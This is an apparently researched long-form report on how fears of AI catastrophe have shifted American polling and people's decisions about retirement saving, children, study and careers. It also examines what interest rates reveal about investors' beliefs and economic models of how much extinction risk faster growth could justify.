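The clearest comparison for judging whether the events from July to September changed public opinion comes from Reuters/Ipsos, which asked the same question in August and September. In August, 36% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society. In the poll that ended on 20 September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down, 39% did, according to The Straits Times, the highest share since the pollster began asking in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, the three-point rise could easily be chance.

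Quinnipiac's repeated question about whether AI does more harm than good in daily life, mentioned earlier, also found little change between March and September.

YouGov's reports, by contrast, describe rising concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* during a week of warnings about the technology.

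The American results don't necessarily conflict. Someone who was mildly uneasy about the pace of AI in February and badly frightened in September would answer "too quickly" both times if the other choices were "about right" and "too slowly". Her answer could change if she were asked whether the risks are *very* serious. The warnings may therefore have made worried people more worried without worrying many others.

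Worry had also been growing for years before the summer. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) reports how people chose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks, such as lost jobs and privacy. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, while the share choosing the benefits fell by about nine points. Much of the rise must therefore have come from a fall in the share who were unsure. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier, and that the figure for adults under 30 rose from 62% to 75%. In late June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found that young adults' excitement about AI had dropped while their concern had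 kept growing.

During a long rise like this, people can easily mistake a change that was already under way for an effect of the latest event. If concern grows by six points a year, as it did in Gallup's series, a September poll will on average be three points higher than a March poll, with or without a dramatic resignation in between.

People mostly held their opinion about the speed of AI before the September warnings. The warnings may have strengthened it, especially among Democrats, but nobody has yet published a survey that asked the same people about pace in both the spring and the autumn. Annenberg is best placed to do something close to this, because 93% of the people in its first survey returned for its second, which ended on 19 July, before the warnings.

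It's also too early to know whether any increase will last. AP-NORC finished its interviews 20 days after Coxon's post, when the story was still in the news. The concern about extinction that YouGov found after the March 2023 open letter had faded noticeably by the end of 2024.

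## What people say they have changed in their lives

Few people seem to have reorganised their lives around AI, and many of those who have either work on AI safety or belong to online communities that discuss it constantly. Their accounts show what fear of AI can lead people to do, but not how common such changes are. Surveys of larger groups ask mostly about jobs and money, and rarely about extinction.

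### Saving less for retirement

Nate Soares, who puts the chance of extinction by AI within ten years at more than 50%, is probably the best-known person to have stopped saving for retirement. In October 2026 he said that he had not paid into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for a decade, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. The account dates from his time at Google, and IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* says he stopped paying in when he moved to full-time work on AI alignment. Anyone who leaves an employer has to stop paying into its plan, so this alone is weak evidence that he gave up saving. His statement that he doesn't save for retirement at all is stronger evidence.

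Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a different reason in 2023 for not paying into his 401(k). He wanted money he could get to quickly if AI led to armed conflict or another disaster, according to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*. By August 2025 he no longer expected humanity to be around when he reached retirement age, Tangermann reports in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*.

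In an online essay, a Londoner recalled an AI alignment researcher telling him in 2022 that nobody at the researcher's workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The story is second-hand, and some readers replied that they still paid into their pensions.

Even very worried people don't generally stop saving for retirement. In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety specialists about their risk estimates and their finances, and Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises the answers.

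| Person | Estimate of the danger from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction in the next century, unless humanity changes course | Pays in the maximum |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Continues |
| Nate Soares | More than 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Stopped |
| David Krueger | More than 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
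| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Extinction possible; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Unchanged |

Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic of the six, saves as much as he can. He said that there is still a 0.1% chance of survival, and that in that case he would rather not be poor, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. Mowshowitz keeps planning for retirement partly because it gives him and his family peace of mind.

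Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, saves more because he fears that AI will make it hard to earn a living. Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026) reports that he has invested in companies that make memory chips and run data centres for AI, and keeps about half his money in global share indexes. If AI matters less than he expects, he will lose money on those companies but still have many years of pay to make up the loss.

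Whether people save seems to depend more on when they expect the danger than on how large they think it is. The two who don't save both think a catastrophe is likely within ten years, while Yampolskiy's estimate covers a century. But Mowshowitz saves even though he thinks much of the risk lies between two and twenty years away, and six people are too few to establish a pattern.

Elon Musk has also told people not to bother saving for retirement, for the opposite reason. He expects AI and robots to produce so much wealth that savings will be irrelevant, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Business Insider then asked its newsletter readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving. About 94% of the roughly 200 who replied said they would stick to their plans, according to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*. The respondents were self-selected and were reacting to Musk's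 prediction of abundance, so the result doesn't show whether fear of extinction changes how people save.

Any future survey on this would also need an earlier figure for comparison. Fortune (2022) reported that in a 2022 study by the investment company Fidelity, 45% of workers aged 18 to 35 saw no point in saving for retirement until things returned to normal. That was eight months before ChatGPT came out, when they had a pandemic, inflation and a war in Ukraine to worry about. If a survey found the same result today, many people would attribute it to AI.

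### Spending sooner

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace in 2023 that they were not saving for university for their children, then eight and six. Sharon, who used to manage company finances, had always been careful with money, but that year the family planned an extra, very expensive holiday. She also hadn't gone back to an office job, because she no longer saw the point.

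The Korineks expected AI to become smarter than most humans, which would make a degree much less useful. That is different from fearing that their children will die. The older child won't turn 18 until about 2033, so it is too early to say whether the family will regret the decision.

Smaller changes are more common in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong discussion from around 2022. One person had cut payments into a 401(k) because the money would be out of reach for almost forty years. Another, who used to save fanatically to retire early, had started to spend more. But this person had also taken time off during the pandemic and found that not working didn't suit them, which would be a good reason to give up on early retirement even without AI.

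A third person was planning a long-postponed trip to Thailand and had decided not to wear an uncomfortable mouth guard, because the tooth damage it would prevent was years away. They were still working and saving for early retirement, because having no nest egg would have made them anxious. Most of these changes are easy to reverse if AI takes longer than expected.

### Having children

Krueger has chosen not to have children, which both Dagens PS and Ημέρα list among the effects of his worry about AI. On another forum, a parent wrote that they had put off a second child indefinitely after their AI timelines shortened sharply in 2020, although both partners badly wanted one.

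A young doctor in India took the opposite view in the LessWrong discussion. He thought he would more likely than not be dead by his forties, and that any children he had would probably die in childhood. He still intended to marry and have children, because he thought a short life could be well worth living. He and Krueger both expect catastrophe fairly soon, so the decision to have children also depends on whether someone thinks a short life is better than none.

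Some people who mention AI are thinking about jobs. Business Today's *'Our child won’t find work'* (2025) describes a Reddit post by a woman whose husband had abruptly dropped their plans for a child because he expected AI to take all the jobs. She later wrote that burnout and doubts about whether he could cope as a father might explain it better. The post is anonymous and unconfirmed, but it is a plausible example of someone blaming AI for a decision that has other causes.

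In a United Nations survey of 14,000 adults, one in five expected to have fewer children than they wanted. The main obstacles were cost, insecure work and fear of the future, according to Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults* (2026). AI could contribute to the last two, but no published survey seems to measure how much.

### Study, work and moving

After his second year at Columbia University, Joshua Clymer took a year off to work at the Center for AI Safety. He told Marketplace in 2023 that he didn't expect to go back. He thought AI would replace most jobs within two decades, so he saw little use in spending two more years on a degree. He also wanted to work on preventing catastrophe while he could still make a difference. An officemate had left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so fast.

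Far more students have changed subject because of AI than have dropped out to prevent extinction. In October 2025 Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education, surveyed 3,801 American students online, and 16% said they had already changed their main subject because of AI's potential impact. The figure was 21% for men and 12% for women, according to Digital Watch's *Gallup finds AI is shaping some college students’ academic choices*.

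Many more students had only thought about changing subject. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 47% had given at least a fair amount of thought to doing so because of AI's effect on jobs and industries. The figure was 70% among technology students and 54% among humanities students.

The question was about the job market, so these figures don't measure fear of extinction. Gallup recruited the students from a volunteer panel. Some of those who named AI would probably have changed subject anyway. The survey covered only current students, so it would have missed people like Clymer who had already left. But AI doesn't seem to be a leading reason for leaving. In Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026), a third of students had considered withdrawing in the previous six months, most often because of stress, mental health or cost.

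People also change careers for mixed reasons. One person in the LessWrong discussion was moving from particle physics to AI alignment, partly to help others and partly because they didn't want themselves and their friends to die. Krueger has turned down highly paid work at technology companies. The Indian doctor avoided radiology and surgery because he expected machines to take them over sooner than psychiatry, and he didn't want training that would take more than ten years.

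He also planned to emigrate, and hoped to be a citizen of a richer country within seven years. He feared mass unemployment in which India could not support people who had lost their jobs. He made no plans for a rapid takeover by AI because he thought there would be nowhere to hide.

Older workers are leaving for more ordinary reasons. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *More tech workers are retiring early* that retirement advisers have noticed more technology workers stopping early because they don't want to deal with the changes AI is bringing to their jobs. In the Center for Retirement Research's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* (2026), an economist at Boston College also mentions anecdotes of layoffs among older technology staff. People who stop working early need their savings sooner, so they have reason to save more.

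Hardly anyone in these accounts mentions protesting. One person in the LessWrong discussion had paid to advertise podcasts about AI risk, but thought such efforts looked slightly more pathetic as the time left shrank. Another had stopped caring about long-term political issues and found it relaxing. If others react like this, believing that the timeline is very short could make some of them less politically active.

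### Carrying on much as before

Some people who expect AI to transform the world within their lifetimes have changed very little. The simplest reason is that they can't think of anything useful to do. One person in the LessWrong discussion, who put the chance of an acceptable outcome at about 94%, reasoned that personal preparation would hardly matter, whether humanity solved alignment or died. The exception was investing in a broad share index fund, in case people survived but still needed money.

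Another reason is uncertainty about when AI will arrive. Someone else in the discussion argued that a person who thinks it could arrive in 10 to 200 years, most likely in about 20, should do nothing unusual yet. That person would watch for strong signs that AI was five to ten years away, and then move their money from long-term to short-term savings.

A parent whose two young daughters wanted to be an artist and a teacher often wondered whether there would still be work in those fields in twenty years. But the parent mostly did nothing about it and encouraged them to follow their interests. Kirsch, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks regulation and monitoring could prevent the worst outcomes, and he has not changed his cautious investments.

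### Distress and coping

Several people compare learning about AI risk to hearing that they are seriously ill. Clymer said it felt like getting a diagnosis from a doctor and made him want to go home and hug his parents. On another forum, someone whose timeline had shortened by about twenty years within a few months compared it to a terminal diagnosis, but with added uncertainty and nobody to share it with. This person sought counselling, said antidepressants had helped, and held more parties with people they loved. They were still saving for retirement.

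Loneliness comes up in other accounts too. A doctoral student in London said in 2021 that he felt isolated and a bit crazy because everyone in his laboratory dismissed the danger of AI as science fiction. A year later he had left the course and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him. Working among people who dismissed the danger may have distressed him as much as the danger itself.

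For others the feeling faded with time. One person's insomnia was worse for several months, and then the danger went back to feeling abstract, with occasional flashes of dread. People often credit whatever they were doing when they began to feel better, but some of them would have recovered anyway.

Shorter timelines don't distress everyone. One person in the LessWrong discussion said shorter timelines had greatly improved their mental health, because they found the idea of everyone dying together less depressing than a slow decline in old age. Another became slightly more anxious but valued the steadiness of a normal job.

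Researchers asked Krueger in January 2026 which coping strategies people should learn. Krueger answered that preventing extinction should come first, because no other kind of resilience matters if humanity dies out (Krueger, 2026). That may be true for governments, but it doesn't much help someone who can't sleep because of this fear.

### How far to trust these accounts

Discussions that ask how AI has affected people's lives mostly attract those who have changed something, because they have more to write about. Journalists also favor these people, since a researcher who pays into his pension as usual is less newsworthy, and they often cover the same few. The Atlantic mentioned Soares's retirement account in 2025, and several outlets did so again in October and November 2026. A reader who counted articles might think there were dozens of people like him.

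Plans are also easier to report than actions. A reclusive person in the LessWrong discussion wrote that the prospect of dying before forty had made them consider leaving their parents' house, but that they had not yet done it. When someone later reminded them, they replied that they were staying on a friend's farm and felt healthier. Follow-ups like this are rare, so it is hard to know how many other plans people carried out, dropped or came to regret.

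Fear of losing work probably affects far more people than fear of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. Worry about work also led to most of the larger decisions described here, including some by people who fear extinction as well.

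Fear of extinction and fear of job loss can push people's saving in opposite directions. If 20 of a thousand workers expected extinction and each saved $3,000 a year less, while 60 expected to lose their jobs and each saved $1,000 a year more, total saving would not change. An economist who looked only at the total would conclude that AI had no effect. To detect these effects, a survey would have to ask people what they fear as well as how much they save.

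### Comparisons with nuclear war and climate change

People have feared sudden extinction before. In the 1980s the economist Joel Slemrod compared Americans' saving with the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moves closer to midnight when it considers catastrophe more likely. Americans tended to save less when the clock was closer to midnight, which suggests that fear of extinction can affect a whole country's saving and not only that of a few specialists. But the clock had moved only about a dozen times by then, and tense years also differed from calm ones in inflation, taxes and many other ways.

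For comparison with AI, 52% of 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 said that climate change made them hesitant to have children, according to the newsletter article *52% of Young Americans Say Climate Change Makes Them Hesitant*. The survey was published in The Lancet Planetary Health in 2024.

People who don't expect to have children mostly give other reasons. The same article reports a Pew Research Center survey of 770 Americans under 50 who thought they were unlikely to become parents. In that survey, 57% said they just didn't want children, 44% wanted to focus on other things, and 38% were concerned about the state of the world apart from the environment, which could include AI, war and politics. Cohen (2026) concludes from Pew's data in *Most Americans who aren’t having children don’t want to* that personal preference matters much more than the environment.

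The two surveys are compatible because the first survey's questions were specifically about climate change, while Pew asked how important each of ten possible reasons was. Many in the younger group are also years away from deciding whether to have children, and those who are hesitant now may still have them.

Neither survey can show whether worry lowers the number of births. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about their worries, count their children ten or fifteen years later, and allow for other differences, since the most worried people might have had fewer children anyway. Until someone does this for AI, a poll in which many young people say AI makes them hesitant to have children would be weak evidence that they will have fewer.

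## Whether short timelines should change personal plans

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, thinks AI could seriously change the world within two to five years. He plans for this at work, where he wants a detection system running before AI makes it much easier to design a new disease. In his personal life he has mostly ignored it. He saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead, and looked at past investment returns and energy prices when he decided to buy more solar panels. He is raising his children for a world like the recent past.

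### Planning for the ordinary future

Kaufman considers three possible futures: a catastrophe, a world in which everyone is rich, and a world much like the present. How wisely he invested will hardly matter if everyone is dead or rich in twenty years, but it will matter a lot if AI turns out to be only about as disruptive as the internet. He therefore plans mainly for the ordinary future, where his private choices have most of their effect.

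The argument is right about the rewards of planning but leaves out the sacrifices. Someone who skips holidays from 35 to 45 to build up a pension gives up those holidays in all three futures, but the pension may be useful in only one. If she dies at 45, she will have missed the holidays and never used the pension. She can choose a pension that suits the ordinary future, but how much she pays in should depend partly on how likely that future is.

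The argument also assumes that the two extreme futures would be extreme for everyone. AI could take most people's jobs while companies, land and machines kept or gained value. People who lived on wages would then be poor in a rich world, and savings would matter more to them than in an ordinary retirement. One reader told Kaufman that a person's money and power at a crucial moment might decide whether they live for a very long time. The reader admitted not acting on this idea, partly because they thought AI progress would probably stall first.

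Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in his advice to people worried about AI. In some futures transformed by AI, he writes, nobody needs to prepare, but in others "it is very important that you start with capital". He suggests beginning with good health, good habits and flexibility, which would help in almost any future where people survive.

A 34-year-old reader replied that they would instead save less, stop postponing things they want to do, and think less about life after 60. The reader expects AGI either to destroy humanity or to make the average person much better off. Their plan makes sense if those are the only possibilities, but it doesn't account for the scenarios in which Mowshowitz thinks capital matters. The reader already has substantial savings, so being wrong would hurt them less than it would most 34-year-olds.

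### A retirement example

Suppose a 35-year-old expects her investments to return 4% a year after inflation until she retires at 65. Each $1,000 she saves now would grow to $3,243. She also thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of an abundance that makes savings worthless to her. That leaves a 60% chance that she can use the money, so its expected value is 60% of $3,243, or $1,946. She would get the same amount from a safe return of about 2.2% a year.

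How much less she should save depends on how much she fears being poor in old age. Suppose she would save 15% of her pay if AI did not exist, and that halving her spending would hurt her equally at any income. With only a 60% chance of needing the money, her best ratio of saving to spending falls from 15 to 85 to 9 to 85, so she should save about 9.6% of her pay. If she fears poverty more than this assumes, the best figure could be about 12%.

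Some people with short timelines use a simpler rule, multiplying their normal saving by the chance that AI does not transform the world before they retire. The rule gives 9% here. These estimates ignore any state pension, which would let her save less, and assume her working life is safe until she retires. But they all suggest cutting her saving by between a fifth and two-fifths.

Her expected return would fall to zero only if she put the chance that her savings become useless at about 69%. Even then, if she had no other income for old age, she would want some money in case she reached it. If her employer matched her contributions in full, the expected value of each $1,000 she paid in would rise to $3,892, more than someone who ignored AI would expect from $1,000 without a match.

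She can also change her mind later, but she will then have to save more each year. If she had planned to save $6,000 a year and stops for five years, she will need to save about $8,080 a year for the following 25 years to end up with the same pension. If she cuts her payments by only a third for those five years, she will need to save about $6,690 a year afterwards.

### If capital becomes more valuable after AGI

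The example assumes that abundance makes savings worthless, which leaves out the possibility that AI takes her job while capital stays valuable. The table keeps her 20% chance of catastrophe and changes only the value of savings in the AI future without catastrophe.

| Value of a saved dollar after AGI, compared with an ordinary retirement | Equivalent yearly return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2% |
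| The same | 3.2% |
| Twice as much | 4.0% |
| Five times as much | 5.6% |

If savings would be worth twice as much to her after AGI, this exactly offsets the risk of catastrophe, and she has no reason to save less than she would without AI. If they would be worth more than that, she should save extra. So two people with the same timeline and fear of extinction can sensibly make opposite decisions about their pensions if they disagree about how much savings will be worth to them after AGI.

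Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, shows how strong the reason to save could become. In his model, AI replaces all human workers as soon as it arrives, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The income workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share is proportional to its wealth on the day AI arrives, raised to the power λ (lambda). If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. A household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more if λ is 1 and 46% more if λ is 4.

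When households expect equal shares, they spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they will soon be much richer. When λ is 1, they begin by saving about 80% of what the economy produces. They are all competing for a fixed amount of AI labour, so they give up spending without gaining a larger share.

Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme. The model also leaves out extinction, and all its households start with the same wealth and the same beliefs about AI. Real savers differ greatly, and the differences in wealth matter for anyone with a modest pension. A household with half the wealth of another gets half as much AI labour if λ is 1, but only a sixteenth as much if λ is 4. If control of AI goes mainly to the very rich, an ordinary worker who saves a few thousand dollars more won't get much of it.

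What she owns may matter as much as how much she saves. In Maresca's model, only capital gives a household a claim on AI labour, and lending money does not. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. They can't invest in privately held AI, so they pay extra for the AI shares they can buy. A worker whose job is at risk therefore has a reason to own some AI shares, though this insurance may be expensive. An AI program wrote all of the paper except its preface, so the model is better treated as a suggestion than as established economics.

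### How hard a choice is to reverse

People can act on an uncertain timeline more safely if they can change course when it turns out to be wrong.

| Choice | Cost if AI arrives late or changes little | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing pension payments for five years | Payments about a third higher for the next 25 years | Easy at 40, hard at 55 |
| Taking a year's leave from university | A year's delay | Easy while the university keeps the place open |
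| Leaving university for good | Lower pay, possibly for decades | Harder every year |
| Changing career | Retraining and lost seniority | Depends on the old field |
| Putting off a child | Possibly fewer children than the couple want | Easy at 28, perhaps impossible at 42 |
| Having a child | The ordinary costs of parenthood | Impossible |

Kaufman applies this to his finances as well. He is wary of investments that lock money up, even if they pay well, and thinks his solar panels may have been a mistake because he can't easily turn them back into cash. He might also prefer renting to buying if he didn't already own his home.

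**Leaving university.** A short timeline is a better reason not to start a long degree than to abandon one that is nearly finished. Suppose a student has two years left, each costing her $30,000 in fees and lost pay, and the degree would add $15,000 a year to her earnings for 40 years. At 4% interest, the extra pay would be worth about $297,000 when she graduates, and finishing the degree would cost about $61,000. On money alone, leaving makes sense only if she is at least 80% sure that AI will have made the degree worthless by the time she graduates. For a student who has not yet started a four-year degree, the cost is about twice as high, so the threshold falls to a little under 60%.

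These calculations leave out what else the student could do with the time. A student who wants to work on AI safety may think she can do far more good in the next two years than afterwards. Even so, taking a year's leave first, as Joshua Clymer did, would let her find out whether she is good at the work before giving up her place.

Some evidence suggests that people study less when they expect to die sooner. In a 2023 essay about AI and interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite research on Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to around 60. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. But a genetic test gives much firmer information than any AI forecast. These studies also show only how people respond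 when they expect shorter or longer lives, not whether people who fear AI should respond the same way.

**Changing career.** The same reasoning favours careers with short training. A 25-year-old who chooses a profession that takes ten years to enter is betting that it will still offer jobs well after she turns 35. Kaufman suggests asking how AI is likely to affect a field, how quickly, and whether regulation will slow the change. He would also ask which parts of the work his children enjoy most and how much of the job those parts will make up. If AI took over diagnosis, for example, being a doctor might still suit someone who loves talking to patients but not someone who loves diagnosis.

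A person who expects to lose her job to AI also has a use for savings long before retirement, because a year's expenses in the bank would let her retrain or accept lower pay for a while.

**Having children.** Waiting three years makes little difference to a couple aged 28, but a couple aged 40 may lose their last chance to have a child. Kaufman thinks AI could be a reason to have children earlier as well as later. A couple might ask how much of their wish for a child depends on the distant future, such as seeing grandchildren, and how they would feel if they never became parents. If the early years matter most to them, a short timeline is less of a reason not to have a child. They might also wait if they think genetic technology will soon give children some advantage.

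The moral question is harder, because the child has no say. Some people would think it wrong to create someone with a substantial chance of dying young in a catastrophe the parents foresaw. Some philosophers also hold that we have a strong reason not to create bad lives but no matching duty to create good ones, so nobody would wrong a child by not having it. Parents may also have less time to work on reducing the danger.

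Others agree with the Indian doctor who planned to have children despite expecting an early catastrophe. For most of history parents knew that a child might well die young, and few people now think those parents were wrong to have children. The catastrophe may also never come, in which case a child that a couple decided not to have might have lived eighty years or more. The disagreement is partly about whether an early death makes a life bad or only shorter than it should have been, and a better AI forecast wouldn't settle that.

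### What interest rates show about investors' beliefs

If investors expected catastrophe or abundance, they would have less reason to save, and economists should be able to see this in interest rates. Chow and colleagues start from a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation and g is the growth rate of the economy. ρ (rho) measures how much people prefer money now to money later, partly because they might die first. σ (sigma) measures how strongly they want to keep their spending steady over time.

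A higher risk of extinction raises ρ, because people have less reason to save for a year they may not live to see. Faster growth raises g, and people who expect to be much richer soon would rather spend now. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers must offer higher rates. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add about two percentage points.

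Actual rates were far lower. At the end of 2022 the US government could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% above inflation, and in 2021 Britain sold a 50-year bond at 2.4% below inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, people with short timelines could borrow cheaply or bet that rates would rise. A bet on rates could pay out while everyone is still alive, as soon as other investors become worried, but a loan still has to be repaid if AI doesn't transform the world.

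Low interest rates are better evidence against confident belief in a short timeline than against moderate fear. The 35-year-old saver would need a return of about 5.8%, rather than 4%, to make up for the 40% chance that her money becomes useless. If everyone shared her beliefs, rates should be noticeably higher, by nearly two percentage points. But if everyone put the chance at only 10% over 30 years, rates would rise by less than 0.4 points, which an ageing population could easily offset.

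The July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields (the interest that bonds pay) around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if AI news had made investors expect rapid growth or extinction.

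To see whether this could be chance, they compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Random dates produced changes as extreme about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side, and 13% of the time over 30 days on either side, which makes the 30-day result much less convincing. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner, and yields hardly changed around the other 13.

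In a simple version of the standard theory, these falls would mean that investors came to expect slower growth, or a lower chance of extinction or extreme abundance. Over all 30 releases, the falls would add up to a drop of about 2.9 percentage points in the yearly chance investors gave to extinction or extreme abundance. That is hard to believe, because they would have had to start with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, unless other news kept pushing it back up. Yet the whole 30-year rate was only 1.6% in late 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also call the figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

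AI could lower interest rates if it makes shareholders richer while workers expect to become poorer, because workers would then buy safe bonds even as the whole economy grows faster. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a newer paper by Maresca that models this. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. His 2025 model had predicted one-year rates of about 10% to 16%. Since two reasonable models by the same economist predict opposite changes in rates, the direction of rates can't by itself show what investors believe.

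Another explanation is that the rich save much of what they gain from AI, and their savings push rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields mean investors have become less hopeful about growth. They suggest that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against a US government default did not clearly change around the releases.

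The result also depends on which models the researchers count. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around releases of closed models but rose by about as much around releases of open ones, and the combined effect was roughly zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about how powerful it becomes, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

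Even if the standard theory is right, investors may not act on what they believe. One reader of the original essay by Chow and colleagues compared the situation to a losing hand in a card game, where the best strategy is to assume the right cards can still come. People who fear extinction might likewise plan for the futures in which they survive, much as Kaufman plans for an ordinary future. Roman Yampolskiy pays into a pension, and his payments affect the bond market in the same way as those of someone who has never worried about AI.

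## From fear to support for policy

Two people who both think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can want opposite policies. Someone with that estimate has reason to support slowing AI down only if they also believe that a delay would lower the risk, that a less careful rival wouldn't take the lead, and that people would gain more in safety than they would lose by waiting.

### When a slowdown would help

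Suppose the risk is 10% if the leading companies carry on as they are, and a two-year pause would let them cut it to 7%. A rival that refuses to pause might overtake them, and its AI would carry a 15% risk. If the chance of being overtaken is 20%, the total risk with a pause is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 15%, or 8.6%, so the pause lowers the risk. If the chance is 50%, the total is 11%, so the pause raises the risk.

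In the July 2026 staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone at once. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the same dilemma among executives, who increasingly want governments or rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

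An agreement to slow down would be difficult to reach, both among companies and between countries. Sam Altman said that companies would have to slow down in a way that doesn't feel like "collusion among the frontier labs", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals agreeing to hold back their products. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks a deal could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. This is probably because satellites can see missile silos, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one used for ordinary storage. China has called the American proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

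### How much risk faster growth could justify

Economists have tried to work out how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. In 2024 Charles Jones modelled a choice between ordinary growth and AI that makes growth much faster but might kill everyone. He found that the justifiable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

Growiec and Prettner extend this approach in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity. If AI never takes over the economy, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If it does, consumption might grow by 30% a year, but there is also a chance that everyone dies at once. The planner measures well-being from consumption C with a standard formula:

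u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here θ (theta) measures how fast extra wealth loses its value, and death counts as zero well-being. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When θ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. For any θ above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much wealth grows.

The table gives the results for a planner who discounts future well-being by 3% a year. The last column covers a different case, in which AI brings fast growth and then certainly causes extinction at a known date.

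| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Years of fast growth needed to make up for certain extinction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 |
| 1 | 45% | 42 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 |
| 2 | About 0.001% | 379 |

Two planners could therefore agree on every fact about AI, yet one could accept a 45% risk of extinction while the other refused a 0.01% risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, because most studies of how individuals treat risk suggest values in that range. They also warn that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks.

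The very small figures also depend on an assumption about how good life already is. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, below which they would die. If θ is 1.5, such people already have 99.5% of the greatest well-being possible, so even unlimited wealth could hardly improve their lives. If they consume only 100 times the subsistence level, the same formulas raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 6% when θ is 1.5, and from about 0.001% to 0.5% when θ is 2. θ still matters enormously, but the 0.28% figure depends too heavily on assumed consumption to be quoted as the economically acceptable risk.

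The model also counts only consumption. Someone with little use for a second car might still accept some risk to cure her cancer or live another twenty years. Including such benefits would raise the acceptable risk, especially for people who put a low value on extra wealth.

This model describes a choice to give up AI for good, which most people who want to slow it aren't asking for. We can use the same formulas to judge a one-year delay when the risk is 10%. If θ is 1, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk to about 8.9% or less. If θ is 1.5, it is worthwhile even if the risk stays at 10%, because everyone gets another year of life before facing the risk and loses very little by becoming rich a year later. This calculation assumes that no rival gets ahead during the delay, and it leaves out people who will die that year of something AI might have cured.

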